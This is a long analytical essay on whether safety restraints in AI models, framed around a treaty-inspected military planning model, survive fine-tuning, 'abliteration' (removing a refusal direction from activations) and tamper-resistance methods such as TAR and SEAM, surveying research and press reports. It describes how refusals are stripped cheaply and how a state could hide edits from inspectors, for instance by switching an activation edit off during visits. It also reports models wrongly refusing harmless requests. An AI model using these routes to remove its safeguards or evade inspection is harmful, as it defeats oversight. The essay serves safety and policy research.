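It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited publicly downloadable fine-tuned models, comparing each model's safety score, from 0 to 100, with that of the official chat version from the company that built the original. Eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, scored 4.9 points lower on average. One of the eight is Meta's base model, which never had the chat version's safety training. Without it, the average drop is about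 3 points. There was no average drop among four models based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or among four based on a larger Llama model with 8 billion weights.

Individual models' scores varied widely around these averages. One Qwen model scored 18 points higher than the original, while one Llama model scored 14 points lower. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. All four small Qwen models refused more harmless requests than the original did.

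The audit is weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. The official chat versions of the two small models scored only 56 and 64, so they had less restraint to lose than GPT-3.5. The grading was also noisy, since the three language models that classified each answer all agreed in only 22% of cases. Still, the audit makes it hard to argue that harmless fine-tuning always weakens a restraint. A safer conclusion is that nobody can tell whether it has done so without testing the updated model.

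### The same training, different scores

Testing after each update is difficult because fine-tuning also makes the scores less stable. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council set out to study how fine-tuning affects safety, but first had to ask whether they could measure it reliably. They fine-tuned two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Mistral AI, on about 14,600 harmless examples from the Alpaca or Dolly datasets. They repeated each training run five times and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and scored each model by the share it fulfilled.

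The five repeats used the same examples and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the 440 unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests due to chance alone.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals' did. The researchers warn that someone who runs a test only once could draw the wrong conclusion from a chance result.

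Every combination of model and training material made the model substantially less safe, so the overall direction was clear. But inspectors usually have to decide whether a particular model meets a threshold. Suppose a treaty requires the planning model to refuse at least 95% of test requests, and the staff updates it with new supply data. If seeds matter as much as they did in the most extreme case, the updated model could pass comfortably with one seed and fail with another.

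Inspectors can average out the variation between tests of one model by repeating the test several times, or remove it by switching off the random choice of words, so that an unchanged model should give the same answers each time. Neither method reduces the variation between training runs, because each run produces a version whose restraint is stronger or weaker than that of the others, and the state will use only one of them.

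The test can change too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a fine-tuned model had failed the company's safety check. The customer reported repeating an earlier job that had passed, with the same examples, settings and seed, and this time it failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, but the exchange doesn't establish exactly what went wrong. Inspectors should keep a copy of the certified model and run it through the same test as the updated one, to see whether the model has changed or only the test.

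### Accident or breach

Suppose the planning model refused 99% of the test requests at the first inspection and refuses 70% a year later. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. But the inspectors can't tell whether the general staff removed the restraint on purpose or lost it in a routine update, because either can cause such a drop.

How much restraint a model has lost can be a poor guide to whether someone removed it deliberately. Deliberate removal did do more damage in the experiments on GPT-3.5, so a model that refuses almost nothing should arouse more suspicion than one that refuses 70%. But the published models that Han and Takahashi audited don't follow this pattern. One whose maker had stripped out its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower than the original, and one trained on harmful material scored 2.7 points lower, while a model intended for writing computer code scored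 13.5 points lower. Three models, graded this noisily, are enough to show that the size of the loss can mislead, but not to support a broader theory.

The training records would be better evidence. If the examples pair requests for attack plans with answers that comply, the restraint was clearly removed on purpose. The loss was probably an accident if the examples are fuel tables and maintenance manuals, though a state that wanted to remove the restraint could make it look accidental. The staff might also have seen the loss in their own tests and not reported it, which would turn an accident into a breach without any further training.

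This ambiguity is a reason not to make a treaty depend on intent. To enforce a rule against deliberately removing a restraint, inspectors would have to prove what the staff meant to do. They would only have to establish what the state did if the rule instead required it to re-test its model after every update and not to use a version that fails. Qi and his colleagues suggest a similar rule for downloadable models, whose licences could require anyone who fine-tunes them to pass certain safety checks before releasing the result. They add that such terms can be difficult to enforce, and the same would be true between states.

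The duty would also have to fall on whoever changes the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that "downstream developers", who modify models that others built, can weaken safety features intentionally or not, and that this can make rules for the original developer ineffective. Downstream developers may also know too little about the underlying model to spot the damage, and the original developer can't foresee every change. A general staff that adapts a downloaded foreign model could therefore lose the restraint without noticing, even if the company that built the model had done everything a treaty required.

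The inspectors would be better placed if the state rented its model from a foreign provider. The provider has the uploaded examples, the date of each training job and the results of its own safety checks. It could give these to the inspectors and withdraw a version that failed. But it would not be neutral, since it answers to its own government and wants to keep the state as a customer. Outsiders also have trouble checking a provider's work. When Fraser and her colleagues tried some of their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, they had so little information about the fine-tuning, and so little control over it, that they found the results hard to compare with the rest.

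If the state runs its own model, only the state holds those records. It can hand over a complete file on the fuel tables and leave out a second training run that took an hour, and no provider has a copy to compare with the file.

A state with serious military ambitions has good reasons to prefer this arrangement even if it has no wish to cheat. It would not want to send war plans to a foreign company, or to depend on a model that the company can retire. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to give less if safety or compliance requires it.

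## Activation edits: removing refusal without retraining

A state that runs its own model may not need a second training run to remove the model's refusals. In 2024, researchers showed that removing one pattern from a model's internal signals could stop it from refusing. This took no training and no examples of harmful answers. Training records can help inspectors tell a deliberate breach from an accident, but this kind of edit doesn't produce any.

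### A toy model with two signals

As a language model processes a request, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The model's weights stay the same between requests, but its activations depend on what the user has asked.

Suppose the planning model's list had only two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for refusal. A request for a defensive plan might produce (3, 0), and a request for an unprovoked attack (7, 4). Later layers turn the list into an answer, and the high second number makes that answer a refusal. Setting the second number to zero gives (7, 0), which keeps the information about the attack but removes what caused the refusal, so the model writes the plan. Adding 4 to the second number for the defensive plan gives (3, 4), and the model refuses that request.

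A real model's list has thousands of numbers, and no single number represents refusal. Refusal can still correspond to a fixed pattern across the whole list, which researchers call the refusal direction, and an edit can remove that pattern and leave the rest. The more the pattern overlaps with others, the more the edit damages them. If refusal and military knowledge shared most of a pattern, for example, removing one would damage the other.

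The edit can change the model's activations as it runs, or change its weights once so that the refusal pattern never appears. Both produce the same behaviour but leave different traces for an inspector.

### Thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested activation edits on 13 downloadable chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, they looked for a pattern in its signals that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the pattern removed, they refused far fewer, and a separate model classified many of their answers as unsafe.

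Removing the pattern might have broken something that refusal depends on, so the researchers also ran the reverse test. They added the pattern to the signals on 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The same pattern could therefore turn refusal off and on. The researchers say they don't know what it represents, and that it might be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal.

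The edit had little effect on general ability. The table shows scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family on MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
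| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which scores fell every time. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so the drop may come more from losing restraint than from losing knowledge.

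Arditi and his colleagues put the computing cost for a 70B model at under 5 dollars, compared with under 200 dollars for fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat a year earlier. The edit was less thorough, though. On a second test, which had 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% with Meta's standard safety instructions and 62.9% without them. Anyone who holds the model can leave those instructions out. For the edited Qwen 72B, including Qwen's own standard instructions made almost no difference (78.0% with them, 79.2% without).

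### More than one direction

Later researchers agree that such edits work but dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also found whole regions, which they call cones, where every direction controls refusal. Edits using their directions had smaller side effects, with a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA scores on average. These findings don't help an inspector, because there are more ways to make the edit and the more refined ones have fewer side effects.

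A treaty restraint covers one narrow kind of request, so it matters whether different kinds of refusal share a direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds in three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals to help with crime, answer vague questions, or attempt tasks the model can't do. The directions clearly differed, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. (Son and colleagues found a closer match between their two kinds, so the overlap probably depends on the models and the questions.) Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse almost everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded.

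Removal was more selective: when Joad and colleagues removed the direction for one kind of refusal, the models stopped refusing between 0% and 74% of a mixed set of requests, depending on the model and the direction. When they removed a direction drawn from all 11 kinds, the models stopped refusing 70% to 87%. An edit aimed at refusals in general might leave part of the planning model's restraint in place, and an edit aimed only at that restraint might leave the other refusals mostly intact. The second case is worse for inspectors because a general safety test could miss the edit.

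A narrow edit may also be harder to make. The planning model has to distinguish an unprovoked attack from a defensive operation, and requests for both involve the same maps, units and weapons. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a test in which Petrov compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and found no direction that controlled refusal. One negative result is weak evidence. A state that failed with a narrow edit could also still use a broad one or go back to fine-tuning.

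### Newer models

Some developers have tried to harden models against these edits. Young tested whether newer models are harder to edit. He applied several kinds of edit to five pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer release, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

The result depended on the model and on the edit. The newer OLMo model looked much more resistant than the older one under one kind of edit, refusing 65.0% of the requests compared with 3.6%, but it refused only 10.8% under another. The simplest edit did not reduce refusals on Gemma 4, which refused 89.3% of the requests before and 90.1% afterwards, while the most effective edit brought the rate down to 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues had seen much the same when they fine-tuned Gemma 2. Some edited models that other people had shared online refused less than Young's own. For the newest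 Qwen model he tested, one of these refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for his best version.

Young's paper is a single-author preprint, and its numbers are noisy. When he repeated the edits on his two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 points, and in one case by 25. Nobody has checked his automatic judge against human readers on edited models. These problems make it hard to rank the models, but they are unlikely to account for a fall from 89% to 0.6%.

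In Young's 42 edited models, the average score across five ability tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. As with fine-tuning, this does not mean the newly permitted answers are good. Young cites a security test in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score for doing the task well only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### From a research paper to a free tool

The technique is now called "abliteration", and people who aren't researchers can use it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing downloadable models, up from about 600 in 2024. A free program automates abliteration, and the user types only two lines of instructions.

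In an investigation reprinted by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Financial Times staff used such a program to remove the restraints from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had declined to discuss.

Many of the figures in this coverage come from people with something to gain. The Financial Times ran its tests with Alice, a company that sells AI security, and Alice's chief executive is also the source for NPR's statement that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. The program's developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He is promoting his own work, and the article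 includes no independent check of his claims. Google did not dispute the general point and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

NPR does not say who made the count of 6,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, but it includes models labelled "uncensored", so comparing the two figures can't show a trend. Such counts also measure uploads rather than use, and Young alone added dozens by publishing most of the models he had edited. Still, quirks of labelling can't easily explain a tenfold rise in about two years. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a start-up now rents out access to edited models through a web browser, so users don't need a computer that can run them.

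The best evidence about a very capable model comes from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques, including abliteration, got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Press accounts differ on the refusal rate after abliteration. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6%, and DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* gives 3%, down from over 90%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) adds that the edited model could still do most of its normal tasks.

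According to DonanımHaber, the team had no previous experience with the method, and the edit cost about 4,400 dollars in computing. That is nearly a thousand times what Arditi and colleagues spent, probably in part because GLM-5.3 takes so much computing to run, but it is still a trivial sum for a government. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private, so it has an interest in showing that downloadable models are unsafe. But anyone with enough chips can repeat the test, and the maker of a publicly shared edit of GLM-5.3 claims a similar result, 7.5%, according to Stokel-Walker.

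A general staff can hire people who understand the method, so it hardly needs a hobbyist's program. The edited copies that others have made public matter more if the staff's planning model began as a downloadable one. The staff could then swap in a copy that a stranger had already edited, and truthfully tell inspectors that the staff itself had never altered the model.

### What an inspector could still notice

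Activation edits involve no retraining, so an inspector who looks for training examples, logs or hours of heavy computing may find nothing. An edit to the weights changes some of the numbers in the file but not how many there are, so the file stays the same size. Scores on standard tests of ability would differ by a point or two, which is often within the tests' margin of error.

Inspectors could detect any edit to the weights by comparing the model file with the certified copy, for instance by its hash (a short digital fingerprint). This comparison would miss an edit that changes the model's internal signals while it runs, just as it would miss a detachable adapter, so inspectors would also have to check the software that runs the model.

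They could also repeat the refusal test if they had access to the model in use. A fall from 90% to 5% would be obvious. But the simplest way to score the test, counting typical refusal phrases, becomes less reliable after an edit. Young measured how well phrase-counting agreed with his automatic judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Edited models often comply and then add a warning or disclaimer, which phrase-counting scores as a refusal. An edited planning model could therefore look more restrained than it was, so someone would have to read the answers.

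Harmless requests may be just as useful for detecting an edit. Most models wrongly refuse some of them, and these mistaken refusals became significantly rarer in 41 of Young's 42 edited models. The exception was Gemma 4 after the edit that failed. If the certificate recorded how often the planning model refused legitimate work, a sudden drop in that rate would be a reason to investigate. It would not prove a breach, because a general staff has good reasons to reduce mistaken refusals by legitimate means.

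A more sensitive check compares probabilities instead of answers. Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless requests and calculated the probability each edited model gave to the same words. On average, the probability per token was between 0.4% and 24% lower than in the original. An exact copy should show no difference, so inspectors who kept the certified model could detect small changes without asking about attack plans. The lightest edits might be hard to distinguish from technical noise, because Young found that storing one model's numbers in a different format also shifted its probabilities. Any permitted update would shift them too.

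In principle, inspectors could look at the model's internal signals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. When a wording trick suppresses the refusal, the harm signal can remain. If the same holds for edited models, an inspector who asked for an attack plan might see a strong harm signal with no refusal signal after it. That would be better evidence of tampering than a low refusal rate, which can also result from an ordinary update. But the state would have to let foreign inspectors look inside its planning model while it was running, and if the edit acts only on the signals, staff could switch the edit off for the visit.

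## TamperBench: testing models built to resist tampering

A state that holds its model can remove a restraint by fine-tuning the model or editing its internal signals. In most of the experiments so far, the developers had trained their models to refuse, but not to keep refusing after someone changed the weights. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals withstand such changes, a property known as tamper resistance. If one of them worked, inspectors could worry much less about what happens after they leave, because the planning model's restraint would survive any changes the general staff made to the weights.

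So far, no method of training a finished model to resist tampering has held up when other researchers tested it thoroughly. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start has worked much better, but this approach is poorly suited to a model that plans military operations.

### Two designs

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack during training. The developer's software repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy comes out less harmful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the method in a form that simplifies to

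*L*(*w*) = average of *S*(*a*(*w*)) + λ*R*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights and *a*(*w*) for the weights after a simulated attack *a*. *S* measures how far the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, averaged over the simulated attacks. *R* measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and λ sets how much that loss counts. Ordinary safety training reduces *S*(*w*), the model's harmfulness before any attack, while TAR reduces its harmfulness after an attack, but only for the kinds of attack the developer simulated.

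SEAM, a later design, lets harmful retraining go ahead but makes it damage the model. Let *H* be the model's error on harmful answers, which an attacker wants to reduce, and *B* its error on ordinary work. After one small step of harmful retraining, the error on ordinary work is roughly

*B*(*w* − η∇*H*(*w*)) ≈ *B*(*w*) − η∇*B*(*w*) · ∇*H*(*w*)

The last product is negative when the two errors grow in opposing directions. SEAM trains the model until they do, so a step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

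This would be very attractive for a treaty, since a general staff that retrained its planning model would ruin the model. But the formula describes only one small step from the certified weights, and after many steps the two directions may no longer conflict. There is also no reason to expect an edit that doesn't follow the direction of *H* to cause the damage.

### Why early claims failed retesting

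*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust under the rigorous tests its developers ran. They tried 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of those tests and also examined RepNoise, an earlier method that pushes a model's internal signals on harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

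For RepNoise, the researchers used the same released model, examples, settings and software as the original study. They changed only the order of the examples, running each attack five times with different shuffles. At two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2-Chat after the same attack. Fraser and colleagues had found that chance differences between training runs make safety scores hard to interpret. Here, such differences help the attacker, who can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

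The same thing happened with TAR. Qi and colleagues tested the version meant to make a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which TAR's developers had treated as their main case. The developers also made a version to protect refusals, but reported only a marginal benefit. The protected model scored about 25% on a four-option test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, no better than guessing. The original paper reported that two of three attacks failed to raise this score and the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

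Attacks also became more reliable when the researchers used a widely used training program instead of the one TAR's developers had written. TAR's developers had themselves found that fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter largely broke the protection, but did not emphasise this in their claims. Where TAR did resist, it seemed to be because retraining became unstable in its first few steps, a problem an attacker can avoid.

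The format of the questions could also hide what a model knew. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on questions in the usual test format and over 45% on the same questions in the model's normal chat format. TAR's developers released a version that fixed this weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The corrected version had also lost a lot of general ability, as the table shows. The last two rows give the share of harmful requests the model answered, so a higher number there is worse.

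| Test | Llama 3 8B | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The harmful requests in the last two rows were general ones, unrelated to TAR's target. Protecting the model against one danger had weakened its other restraints, possibly because the extra training undid some of its earlier safety training. A treaty that required special protection for one restraint could have the same side effect.

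Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such methods are useless, but they want developers to state exactly which attacks a protection is meant to withstand. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A certificate for an AI model could carry a similar rating, but a state's military wouldn't be limited to common tools or a fixed amount of time.

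### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

These disputes arose partly because each team tested its own method in its own way. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on 21 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist misuse or tampering, including one trained with TAR.

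TamperBench uses nine kinds of tampering. Eight are fine-tuning: two use harmless examples, to imitate accidental tampering, and six use harmful ones. The ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, much as a state that wanted to remove a restraint would. They ran about 7,500 trials in all.

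TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, a test in which a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high if it complies with the request and is specific and convincing. This is more informative than a refusal rate, because a model that agrees to help but gives a vague answer gets a low score. A high score doesn't establish that the answer would work.

The researchers also ignored any result in which tampering lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5% afterward. Without this limit, the search could select a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. When the researchers removed the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful after one kind of tampering scored 18% on MMLU-Pro,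 down from 59%.

The MMLU-Pro cap is a reasonable but rough check that a tampered model is still worth using. When tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. The check is rough because MMLU-Pro is a single exam, and TamperBench used a sample of only 560 questions.

Under these rules, all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special protection, that score ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of tampering that used harmful examples had similar effects. The most effective kind overall averaged 0.84 across the models, and the other five averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Disturbing a model's internal signals was less effective, at least in the larger of these models.

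That differs from what Zhang and colleagues found with Gemma 2, which withstood five of their six methods. TamperBench didn't include any Gemma models, so it can't show whether some developers have found safety training that is harder to remove. The training that turns a base model into an assistant didn't consistently make the models it tested less harmful after tampering. The assistant versions of Qwen3 were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering than the base versions (0.76 against 0.84 on average for the 4B size), while the assistant versions of Llama were usually more harmful. This seems to be because Llama's assistant versions write better answers, including to harmful requests.

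The exact scores depend on the grading model. With a different one, the average for the unprotected Llama 3 8B after malicious tampering was 0.76 instead of 0.85, but the comparisons between base and finished models came out the same way.

### Larger models and harmless data

A state's best model would have far more than 8 billion weights, so it matters whether larger models resist tampering better. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples, using low-rank adapters.

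| Family | Score of the 8B model | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |

TamperBench also reports results for a second method on Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.89 for the 8B version. The results cover only two models and two methods, but they don't suggest that a larger model keeps its restraints better. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a more capable model could well score higher once it stops refusing.

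No one knows whether the largest models behave the same way. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that much depends on how the number of retraining steps needed grows with model size, and that nobody has studied this rigorously.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples also made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. For the unprotected Llama 3 8B, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of tampering and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Both figures come from searching 40 settings for the most harmful result, so 0.35 is closer to a worst case than to what harmless fine-tuning would typically produce. A general staff that wanted to avoid this side effect could search the same settings for the least harmful result.

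### What the protections achieved

Only two of the five specially trained versions of Llama 3 8B did better than the ordinary model in any respect. One used CRL, a method that trains the model to keep its internal signals for harmful and harmless requests far apart. CRL reduced the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average score after malicious tampering.

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. The improvement looked larger with the alternative grader, which put TAR's average after malicious tampering at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model, partly because it failed to give its answers in the required format. When a language model graded the answers by their meaning, TAR's score rose to 0.24, still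 little more than half the ordinary model's. A less able model also tends to write less specific and convincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent safety may be due to lost ability.

No military would willingly accept a planning model that had lost about half its score on a general exam. If a treaty imposed such a model, the military would have a strong reason to secretly use another.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven protection methods and applied each to three models. Most had almost no effect on the average score after malicious tampering. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two methods cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still became harmful when attacked. For one of these methods, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the scores just as much, so the method itself may not have caused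 the drop. The team used default settings, which may have slightly disadvantaged the methods.

The protections did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers tuned the protections for this attack, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score of one Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. When the researchers went back to the full-strength attack, every protected model scored at least 0.82.

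This could still help inspectors tell an accident from a breach. A routine update to the planning model resembles the weak attack much more than the strong one. If the staff had installed a protection that usually survives routine updates, and the model's refusal rate fell sharply anyway, their claim that it was an accident would be harder to believe. Inspectors would first need evidence that the protection works on a model of that size and with that kind of material, and nobody has produced that evidence yet.

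### Attacks that need no retraining

TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering do not include removing the refusal direction, an edit that requires no training. Kuo and colleagues tested this edit on models protected with TAR and SEAM. They also tried supplying the opening words of a compliant answer, both alone and combined with the edit.

Without an attack, the protected models usually gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests. Under attack, the rate was between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the test and the attack. SEAM did particularly badly. The 8B Llama model it protected answered more than 70% of harmful requests on all three tests after the refusal direction was removed. SEAM is designed so that harmful retraining damages the model, but removing the refusal direction involves no retraining, so it doesn't trigger that damage.

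TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because two of the paper's tables give different success rates, 33% and 77%, for what appears to be the same attack on the same test. The researchers also counted the attack as successful on a request if any of up to 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer, which is generous to the attacker. But ten well-chosen variants achieved 85% of the full effect on average, so most of the effect doesn't depend on trying all 96.

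Kuo and colleagues then added a simulated version of the edit to the training, much as TAR does with fine-tuning. This reduced the success of the attacks by 10–20%. Developers can combine this method with an existing protection, and the result shows that they can partly defend against a known edit. Most of the problem remains, though. Kuo and colleagues think this is because both protections help the model keep refusing under one kind of attack but leave the harmful knowledge in the model, where another kind of attack can reach it.

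Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar view of the whole field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Developers often report that their protections withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in outside tests the best methods last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. The researchers expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protections can only make removing them more burdensome.

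### Leaving the knowledge out

The strongest counterevidence comes from developers who changed what their models learned during initial training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

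Reading that much text closely would take a lot of computing, so the researchers filtered it in two stages. More than 90% of the documents passed a simple search for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and got no further checks. A small language model then judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining text.

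The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one, but did as well on tests of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents about biological threats. They went through the collection twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after training.

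Harmless fine-tuning did not affect them either. Circuit breaking, a protection that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful topics, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

Filtered models resist fine-tuning for longer because it has to teach them the material, whereas a model that only refuses already knows it. For a treaty, filtering also has an advantage over TAR and SEAM. A developer adds those to a finished model, so a state that trained the model itself probably still has the unprotected version. An unfiltered version of a filtered model exists only if the state pays for another round of pretraining. The researchers had no reason to consider this advantage, because they were thinking about models for public release.

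The result has limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small and not competitive with others of their size. The tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, and answering them correctly is far from being able to make a weapon. The developers also ran these tests themselves, and similar claims for other protections have failed when retested. Casper and colleagues describe filtering favourably, but Casper led the original study with O'Brien, so their account is not independent confirmation.

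Running 10,000 steps is not hard for a government either. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the pretraining. The Effective Altruism Forum post estimates that it cost around 200 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be getting good training material, since the documents and test questions they borrowed had cost over 200,000 dollars to make. That cost might stop a small group, but a state can afford it, and a state with a weapons programme already employs people who could write the material.

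A filtered model can also use knowledge it is given. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

### A planner cannot be ignorant of attack

Filtering worked for biological threats but has failed elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it worked there because the unwanted knowledge is precise and sits in a small share of documents. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of their models became easier to manipulate after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies, the filtered ones were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning. They propose that filtering can remove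 knowledge but not a propensity, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can have a propensity without knowing any particular facts.

The planning model's restraint is a propensity, and planning an attack takes mostly the same knowledge as planning a counter-attack. Whether an attack is unprovoked depends on the political situation on the day, which a filter could not find in an old document and delete. A filter strict enough to stop the model planning an invasion would have to remove most of its military history and doctrine, and the model would then be useless for defence.

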